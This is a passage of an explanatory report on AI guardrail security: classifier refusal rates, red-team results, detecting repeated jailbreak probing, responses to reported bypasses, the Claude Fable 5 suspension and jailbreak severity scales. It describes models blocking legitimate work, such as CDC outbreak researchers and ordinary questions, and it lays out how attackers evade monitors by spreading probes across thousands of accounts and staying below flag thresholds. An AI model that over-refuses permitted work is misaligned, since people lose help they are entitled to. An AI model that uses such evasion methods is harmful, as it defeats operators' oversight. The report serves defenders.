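| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

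The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025, but the version of the previous system in the table refused only 0.073% of queries. Two of the intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one. The 0.05% rate, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background. It includes correct refusals as well as false positives.

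Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The researchers counted a vulnerability as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Nobody found one that did this for all eight. These results are encouraging, but the comparison with the previous system is based on very few discoveries. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

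A successful attack may also make the model's answers worse. When the researchers applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This gap suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. AISI's universal jailbreaks reduced it only slightly.

Some experts outside the main red-teaming programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence. AISI's automated technique for attacking the best-defended systems followed in February. The time human red-teamers take to find a jailbreak is therefore no longer a good guide to what a well-equipped attacker can do.

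Later results for Anthropic's models are better, but they don't show how well this design works by itself. Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July. It also relies on classifiers, but Anthropic gave them a much wider safety margin and combined them with other protections, and FAR.AI tested all of these together.

### Retraining on discovered failures

When testers find a bypass, the developer can add it to the guardrail's training data. This can work very well against that particular bypass, as it did when Unit 42 retrained AI judges on its fuzzer's findings. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

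Neither result shows how well the retrained guardrail stops other attacks. Suppose a known technique accounts for 40% of successful attacks on a filter. If retraining stops 99% of those, about 60% of the original attacks will still succeed, and attackers who used the blocked technique may switch to another. Training on a wider range of examples helps only partly. After Pinneri and Louizos trained the larger Llama Guard on paraphrases, rewording still changed about a quarter of its verdicts.

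A team can check whether a filter has learned anything general from retraining by testing it on discovered failures that were kept out of the training data. It is better to hold back every example of a technique, or everything a particular tester wrote, because a random selection would put variants of the same attack in both the training and test data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested its probe only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training. The team also needs to rerun its harmless requests, since a filter can learn to stop an attack by blocking everything that looks remotely like it.

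Companies that rent a filter usually can't retrain it, but they can report the failure to the supplier. Until the supplier fixes it, they can change the filter's threshold or switch off the tool that the attacker is misusing.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Before choosing a supplier, a company can ask which known attacks the supplier's model withstands. FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard in July to give buyers and governments a common basis for this question. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard specifies attacks that a leading model should resist with only the defences that other developers already run in their products. Its first version covers a basic set of popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them.

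FAR.AI calls the standard a minimum. Models that fall short of it are vulnerable to methods that competitors already know how to stop, and even a model that meets it may be vulnerable to other attacks, including some that FAR.AI held back from its tests. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, and private companies could do the same.

The standard is less useful for judging a finished product because it concerns help with weapons and cyberattacks. A model could meet it and still send one customer's order history to another. FAR.AI also argues that weak security is now a choice rather than a limit of technology. That is a fair criticism of developers whose models fail against known attacks, but AISI's success against the best-defended systems suggests that technology still limits security beyond the minimum standard.

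### The application around the model

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is designed to limit the damage from prompt injection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this optional setting, which the company launched for organisations in February and extended to personal accounts in June. The setting limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, including live web access, file downloads, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user. Browsing uses saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

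According to OpenAI's help pages, Lockdown Mode aims to stop the last step of an attack, when data leaves the conversation, but doesn't keep malicious instructions from reaching the model. Users lose some of ChatGPT's most useful features with the setting on, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. Administrators who depend on particular apps can allow them, and specific actions within them, but each exception may give an attacker another way to get data out.

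The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported on 5 November that the security company Check Point had found a way around these restrictions. A flaw in another feature of the ChatGPT application could have let an attacker steal data from chats, and in the desktop version the victim would not have had to do anything. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September. A week before Check Point's disclosure, another company, Parameter Labs, had described a separate flaw in the same feature that could let an attacker take over a user's account.

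Restrictions that don't depend on the model's judgement can fail if another part of the application offers a way around them. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports Check Point's advice that organisations should treat the applications and connectors around a model as possible targets too. A security team should list every route information can take out of an assistant, including features that seem unrelated to AI, and test whether the restrictions cover each one.

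This failure is still easier to fix than prompt injection itself. OpenAI could find and correct the faulty code, but no developer yet knows how to keep a model from ever treating data as instructions.

### The cost of blocking too much

A wide safety margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more legitimate ones. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Many of the people who lose access as a result are defenders. According to Anthropic, its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, as well as ransomware and other plainly malicious uses. They also block a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Debugging and log analysis can also trigger them, although Anthropic considers those cases errors.

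Some of the early errors were hard to justify. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" diverted a user to a weaker model, though Fable 5 later answered the question normally. Diversions can also affect performance on longer tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% when its safeguards diverted responses to Claude Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that this happened on about 15% of tasks. Those tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the diversions may not explain the whole gap.

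Users can work around a block more easily if they know about it. If they don't know that a guardrail has affected an answer, they may rely on that answer or waste time looking for another cause of any problems with it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised for hiding the safeguards that applied when people used Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, and decided to make them visible.

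The most worrying report comes from public health. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* mentions that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. It doesn't explain what they asked or whether the block delayed their work. NOTUS reported that the CDC's parent department had stopped providing staff with access to Claude through its own systems, for reasons unrelated to biology, so it is also unclear how the researchers were using the model. This evidence isn't enough to conclude that a guardrail harmed the outbreak response, but such harm is plausible because scientists trying to contain a disease need to ask detailed questions about the organism that causes it.

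Since Anthropic's August update, Fable 5 has answered many more everyday questions about health, but Anthropic still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledges that the model isn't usable for professional biology research. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to some of its other models with more permissive safeguards. Verification helps with a weakness that Talos found in its logs, where models accepted users' claims of permission because they had no way to check them. But it takes time and could exclude researchers at small or little-known institutions, and a stolen verified account would be more valuable to an attacker.

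A simple calculation can help a team decide how cautious to be. Suppose that blocking a harmless request does harm $C$, and that allowing a harmful one does harm $H$. If the probability that a request is harmful is $p$, blocking does less expected harm than allowing when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If allowing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the team should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That will stop many legitimate users. If the team restricts the assistant's access to data so that a failure is only 19 times as bad, it can allow requests with up to a 5% chance of being harmful. Limiting which records the shop's email assistant can open would protect customers' data and also let the shop answer more of their questions. Filter scores aren't always reliable probabilities, so the team would have to check them against labelled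 examples before using them this way.

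## How to detect repeated probing

An attacker usually fails many times before getting past a guardrail, and a company can record those failures. If a guardrail fails once in every 100 attempts, an attacker will have 99 attempts blocked, on average, before one gets through. If the company suspends each account after its tenth blocked attempt, the attacker has less than a 10% chance of succeeding from any one account. With a guardrail that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 1%.

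In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method had beaten leading filters but raised many flags. A filter that judges each request separately can't take these repeated flags into account, so the institute recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for misuse across many requests or accounts together. The institute used accounts exempt from bans, and says repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned.

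### What to log and join up

Unit 42 advises companies to watch for repeated probing, unusually varied prompts, and repeated failures close to a guardrail's limit. Each signal can also have an innocent cause.

| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many blocked requests from one account | Someone is trying versions until one works | A nurse is asking about overdoses |
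| Many near-identical requests | Software is rewording one request | A business is filling in a template |
| Many scores just below the threshold | Someone has found roughly where the filter's limit is | The user's job involves sensitive subjects |
| Accounts that share a payment card, internet address or timing | One person is running several accounts | Colleagues work in the same office |

The log should include the model's refusals as well as the filter's blocks, because some attempts get past the filter but are refused by the model. It should also include the time, account and filter score of requests that passed, so that the team can see when scores are rising towards the threshold.

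Exact copies of a request are easy to find, but reworded ones are harder. The usual method is to compute an embedding of each request, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Software then compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.

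On a busy service, comparing every new request with every earlier one would take too long. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, avoid this by sorting requests from all accounts into groups and comparing each new request only with the average of each group. The request joins a group if it is similar enough and otherwise starts a new one. When a group has enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to an attack.

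In a test on hacking tasks that an attacker had split among several accounts, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55%. To catch 85% of attacks, the new monitor had to disrupt 4.30% of harmless conversations and the standard one 9.01%. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic because the language model rarely had to read a group.

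The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Over two months, six red-teamers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs and tended to reuse variants of an attack after switching IDs. However, Brown and colleagues simulated the traffic, and real services probably receive far less than one harmful conversation per 100 harmless ones. They report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

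A simpler approach is to compare a whole batch of recent requests with a batch of normal ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) does this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. If $X$ is the recent batch, $Y$ is the normal one and $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between requests, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

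For example, if the average similarity is 0.2 within each batch and between them, the result is 0. If software has filled the recent batch with variants of one request, the similarity within that batch might rise to 0.5, and the result would be 0.3. The operator uses past normal traffic to set the alarm threshold. The detector worked on 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic, but the attacks were attempts to copy a model by asking it many questions, so the detector may do less well against jailbreak searches.

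### The alarm arithmetic

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of those. The number of false alarms depends on the filter's false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | About 3,800 | 90 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 90 | 15% |
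| 0.009% | About 90 | 90 | 50% |

If each alarm takes two minutes to review, a day's alarms would take about 336 hours of staff time at the 1% rate and about 20 hours at the 0.05% rate. Even at the lower rate, more than five out of six alarms would be false, because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one.

The 0.38% and 0.05% rates match the flag rates of Anthropic's original classifiers and the final version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. These classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon. If a company ran ten filters on different subjects, and each wrongly flagged a different 0.05% of requests, it would again have about 5,000 false alarms a day.

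### Scoring accounts over time

The company can get far fewer false alarms from the same filter by counting flags per account. Suppose the day's harmless requests come from 99,990 ordinary accounts sending ten each, and the 100 malicious ones come from five accounts sending 20 each. Suppose also that the filter's false positive rate is still 1% and its errors are independent.

| Flags in a day needed for an alarm | Ordinary accounts that raise an alarm | Attacking accounts that raise an alarm |
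|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 9,600 | 5 |
| 2 | About 430 | 5 |
| 3 | About 11 | 5 |
| 4 | One every five days | 5 |

A filter that is too weak to stop an attack can still help the company find the attacker. An ordinary user will sometimes trigger the filter once by chance but will rarely do so four times in ten requests. The attacking accounts average 18 flags each. Even if the filter caught only 30% of malicious requests, an attacking account would have about an 89% chance of reaching four flags.

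An attacker could stay below four flags a day by sending only two malicious requests daily. Over 30 days, that account would collect about 54 flags, while an ordinary account would collect about three. Counting flags over both a day and a month is therefore worthwhile. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defences of this kind, which keep a user's past requests and answers and block the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

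The weakest assumption is that false positives are independent, because some people's work triggers a filter repeatedly. If 100 of the ordinary accounts belonged to toxicologists, and the filter wrongly flagged 30% of their questions, about 35 of them would reach four flags each day, outnumbering the attackers seven to one. Account scores are good for deciding which accounts to review first, but a company that automatically banned every high-scoring account would lose many of its most specialised users.

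### Responses in rising order

The company can start with responses that cause innocent users little inconvenience. The mildest is to slow requests down. For example, the service could make an account wait one second after its first blocked request and double the wait after each further block. A customer with three blocked requests would wait seven seconds in total, while someone with 20 would wait 12 days.

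A second response is to run extra checks before releasing an answer, which OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may do when a user may be breaking its policies. If the answer passes, the user receives it slightly late. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules. A company could also use a stricter filter threshold only for accounts with many recent flags, so that other customers don't face more false positives.

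If the signals continue, a person should review the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained reviewers consider the flagged message, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems may not fully capture intent. Reviewers need this context to distinguish a toxicologist with legitimate questions from an attacker.

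The last step is suspension. For some violations, OpenAI first sends a warning and permanently closes the account only if the problem continues. When it bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. A suspension does little good if the user can quickly return with a new email address, so a company that suspends accounts also needs some control over who can open one.

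Companies that build products on another developer's model risk losing access to it if they don't act early on repeated probing. If a company repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole company's access to the model. To avoid this, the company can attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one end user, so that OpenAI can block only that user. OpenAI recommends creating the code by hashing the user's email address or internal ID. Hashing always turns the same input into the same scrambled code, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who it is.

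Some mistaken restrictions are harder to undo than others. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier that it has blocked for a policy violation. The limits described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* are temporary, and customers who think they were limited by mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

### What AI companies have published

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports that the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. The company banned 1.45 million in the second half and, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, so they are a poor measure of how many people were trying to break guardrails.

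Appeals give some indication of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. In the next six months, it received 398,000 and overturned 42,000, or about 11%. The rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or because it reviewed appeals more generously. The overturned bans were only 0.4% of all bans in those six months, but the error rate could be much higher because most people with a banned account never appealed.

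Detailed investigations cover far fewer accounts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing cases with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

The best published evidence on linking accounts comes from attempts to copy models, not from jailbreaks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer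 could easily reach.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of 5,380 accounts used by the Chinese company Moonshot. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude. If it spread them evenly over the network, each account sent fewer than six a day, too few to stand out in a count of requests per account.

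Bans didn't always stop the activity for long. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Enforcement also costs providers revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

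### Attackers who leave few traces

Grouping requests by meaning can help when an attacker uses many accounts, but the attacker can adapt. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested a monitor based on Brown and colleagues' design against two automated searches in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026). On 35 harmful requests, the monitor cut one search's success rate from 77% to 0% and the other's from 80% to 9%. Versions of the searches adapted to evade the monitor succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. Blocking a whole group of requests also blocks innocent users whose questions fall into it, and Sabolić and colleagues showed that attackers can cause this deliberately.

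The monitor had no information about accounts, so a real service could do better by also using payment details and IP addresses. One of the searches could make up to 250,000 attempts per harmful request. With a limit of 100 attempts a day, a single account would need nearly seven years to make that many. But Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and each of those would have to make only about 13 attempts.

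An attacker can practise on a downloaded model and filter without raising any flags at the target company, and Sabolić and colleagues cite evidence that attacks can transfer to safety classifiers as well as chat models. If the attacker then sends the real service five finished prompts and the filter blocks two, the account stays below the four-flag alarm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that malicious users may turn to different models at different stages of their work, so no single provider sees everything. In the logs that Talos studied, a claim of permission was often enough to get help, and those cases leave no blocked attempts to count.

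### Legitimate testers and private conversations

Authorised security testers can trigger the same alerts as attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks have this problem and offers approved testers access through a separate programme. Each approval covers a particular person or service, a particular project and a particular model, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen account.

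A company's own red-teamers will also set off its alarms, and it's useful to let them. If several hundred blocked requests from a test account don't produce an alert, the monitoring is broken. The software should therefore score test accounts like any others, but the team that handles alerts can keep a private list of them to avoid investigating colleagues.

Monitoring users over time also requires the company to store their conversations. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and disputes at work, and these records can leak, or an employee can read them without good reason. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. An alarm can have much more serious consequences than a lost account, because OpenAI also notifies the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

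OpenAI agrees not to retain some business customers' data. For these customers, its cybersecurity safeguards can also block individual suspicious requests as they arrive. Anthropic argues that providers need to retain some data to identify misuse in biology. In that field, it found researchers linked to foreign states getting around its controls, including by abusing zero-retention arrangements. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't show how much data providers need or how long they need to keep it.

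A company can do much of the monitoring without keeping every message. To count flags, it needs only scores, times and hashed account IDs. To find reworded requests, it needs embeddings, which require nearly as much protection as the text because they carry much of its meaning. It could store text only for flagged requests, for perhaps 30 days, so that reviewers can check them. In the earlier example, it would store about 10,000 messages a day at a 1% false positive rate, or about 600 at 0.05%, so a more accurate filter also protects privacy. But the company would delete every attack the filter missed, so if someone reports a new bypass, it will have no text to search for earlier uses.

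## How to assess and respond to a reported bypass

A company may learn that its guardrails have failed only when someone outside tells it. Suppose a researcher emails the online shop and says its support assistant sent her another customer's order history. The shop has to check the claim, stop any leak and find out whose data was exposed, without spreading a working attack.

### From the report to the repair

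The team starts by reproducing the result on a test copy of the assistant. The copy should have the live version's model, system prompt and filters, but invented customer records. The time of the conversation and the account name are more useful than a screenshot, because the team can use them to find the exchange in its own logs. The team may not be able to reproduce a bypass from a vague report. Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, pays nothing for reports that lack the detail needed to reproduce the problem.

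A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a few failed attempts don't disprove a report. If an attack works one time in ten, five independent attempts will all fail 59% of the time. The team needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Only the people testing the report need the attack text, and they should store it as carefully as the results of the company's own tests.

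The team then judges severity by what an attacker could get, how reliably the attack works and how many people know about it. If the researcher could get any customer's record just by asking, the shop should contain the bypass immediately and finish the assessment later.

Before changing anything, the team should save the logs and settings, which it will need to work out what happened. It should then contain the problem quickly, even if the measure is crude. The shop can switch off the assistant's access to customer records and have employees answer questions about orders. Blocking the researcher's exact wording is just as quick, but another wording will probably get through.

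The permanent fix depends on which part failed. If the assistant could open any record, the shop needs a check outside the model that lets the assistant open only the sender's records. If a content filter missed a request for dangerous information, someone has to adjust or retrain the filter.

A fix may block the reported prompt and little else, so a tester who doesn't know how the fix works should write new versions of the attack. If the fix stops the original in all 50 trials but 9 of 60 new versions still succeed, the fix needs more work. The team should also run ordinary customer messages through the system before and after the change. If the share wrongly blocked rises from 1% to 3%, a shop that receives 2,000 ordinary messages a day will block 40 more of them. Once the fix passes, the team should add the reported prompt to its regression tests.

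The team also searches its logs for earlier uses of the bypass, going back to the day the weakness first appeared. Searching for the reported text finds only people who used similar text, so for an assistant with tools, it is better to search for the outcome. The shop can list every email in which the assistant sent one customer's record to someone else's address, whatever the incoming message said. That search needs only a record of which files the assistant opened and where it sent its replies, so the shop can keep this log for a year even if it deletes customers' messages after 30 days.

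Finally, the shop tells the people affected what leaked and when. In the EU and the UK, a company that discovers a breach of personal data generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so the notice may be due before the fix is ready. The shop should also inform its model supplier and tell the researcher when it expects to finish the fix, because a researcher who hears nothing may publish the bypass.

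### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

People can agree on every fact in a report and still disagree about its severity, as Anthropic and the US government did in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

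After learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

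At the time of the suspension, Anthropic called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It later tested weaker models and reports that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got requests through in the safety margin, where its filters block requests that are probably harmless.

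Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped establish bug bounties, went further and said no jailbreak had occurred. According to Techzine, she was the only outside expert to review the report, and the supposed jailbreak was reportedly just a short request to repair some code. More than a hundred security experts urged the government to withdraw the order.

The government was worried that people could get a leading model to help with cyberattacks. Officials demanded a fix that would stop all jailbreaks, which security researchers called impossible, according to Myle in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*. The same month, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that supports the researchers. It shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The proof does not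 establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they can do, so a government can still reasonably ask for stronger safeguards.

The published evidence suggests that the bypass was minor, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which stood to benefit from that conclusion. The comparison with weaker models covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found, and someone using the same technique on other software might have found harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5, but doesn't describe how it looked for one. It also doesn't say whether the weaker models were given hints about where to look, which would have made their task much easier. Moussouris's account is valuable because she had read the report and didn't work for Anthropic.

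Because of a minor bypass, users lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and the filter that Anthropic trained in response blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Anthropic says the technique still works in fewer than 1% of cases, and that even then the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a standard way to rate such reports, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores to get a level.

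| Measure | What it covers | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up an expert |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
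| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't quickly block the jailbreak, or if combining it with another known weakness makes it more dangerous.

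Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbroken model would have given attackers a large capability gain by finding the flaw before anyone else could, but finding it today would give them none because every scanner already detects it.

Two invented reports show how the scale separates an alarming demonstration from a dangerous one. In the first, a chatbot in a video with millions of views claims to have escaped its rules and explains how to break into a website. Anyone can repeat the trick, but beginners' security tutorials teach the same thing. In the second, a researcher privately sends the developer a dull transcript in which the model finds previously unknown flaws in several widely used programs and writes working attacks that exploit them. The method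 usually works on the first try, and no other available model can match the results.

| Measure | The video | The private transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None | Very high |
| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low, while the researcher keeps it secret |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The video may still embarrass the developer, but the scale doesn't measure that. Anthropic's own examples are similar. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic rates a harmless demonstration from common tutorials CJS-0 and a publicly circulating prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for a wide range of attacks CJS-4. The private transcript might score lower than that prompt because few people know the method, but an assessor could raise the transcript's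 level because of the flaws in widely used software.

Adding the scores can rank a minor bypass above a dangerous one. Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public trick that helps novices slightly with many tasks could score 1 for capability gain and 4 for everything else, a total of 13. A secret method that reveals one devastating flaw might score 4 for capability gain, 1 for ease and 0 for the rest, a total of 5. An assessor could raise the second rating to reflect the danger, but couldn't lower the first. A team using the scale should look at the capability gain as well as the level.

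If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that bypass offered little or no capability gain and would probably rate CJS-0. It is reasonable to rate a jailbreak lower when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But this also means Anthropic proposed a scale that supports its own side of a recent dispute, which is a good reason for someone else to take charge of the scale.

### The comparison with CVSS

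Security teams already have a common scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* (2026), it rates severity from 0.0 to 10.0, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. Anthropic cites CVSS as an example of the kind of agreed standard that AI lacks.

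CVSS gives vendors, customers and regulators a shared way to describe a flaw. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021) reported that Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. That score describes what an attacker can do to a computer that still runs the faulty software, so it doesn't change when scanners are updated to detect the flaw. The draft jailbreak scale measures how much a model adds to what attackers already have, so its ratings can go out of date as other models improve. A team that records a CJS level should also record the date and the tools used for comparison.

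Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on security practice, argues that CVSS is useful as a common language but a poor guide to what to fix first. A CVSS base score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system or how much a business depends on it. The newsletter cites research suggesting that prioritising by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS and now uses SSVC, a decision framework that accounts for these factors. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, but it doesn't account for how important the affected system is to a company.

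Jailbreak ratings have the same weakness. Resilient Cyber points out that one technique can be a small problem in a customer-service chatbot and a very large one in a model that controls live computer systems. The shop's leak would probably rate CJS-0 even if the assistant exposed all 40,000 customer records, because making it reveal an order history gives an attacker no new hacking ability. The shop should treat the developer's rating as information about the model and rate the incident by what the assistant can reach. It can also check its own logs to see whether anyone has already used the attack.

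0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another score inspired by CVSS. It considers how many models a technique affects, which Anthropic's draft doesn't count, although this matters a great deal when deciding which companies to warn. 0DIN uses the score to sort the hundreds of reports that its bug bounty receives each month. The security organisation OWASP is developing AIVSS, which covers many weaknesses in AI systems besides jailbreaks. The newsletter Resilient Cyber considers OWASP the most natural home for a common scale, because companies that rate flaws in their own products have a credibility problem. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS, but his argument about credibility is sound even if readers reject his recommendation.

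In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond roughly to the first three measures in Anthropic's draft, but Ferreira's list doesn't include the fourth, discoverability. Posting a secret jailbreak online would therefore raise its score under the draft but wouldn't change a rating based only on the three measures Ferreira lists. The stable rating would be easier to compare between developers, but a team deciding how quickly to act would have to consider separately who knows the method.

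The Forum's proposal also has broader backing than the CJS scale, since OpenAI belongs to the Forum but Anthropic didn't name OpenAI among the companies drafting the CJS scale. This makes it less likely that each large developer will end up with its own scale. The credibility problem remains, because the companies behind the Forum make the models that the framework would rate.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

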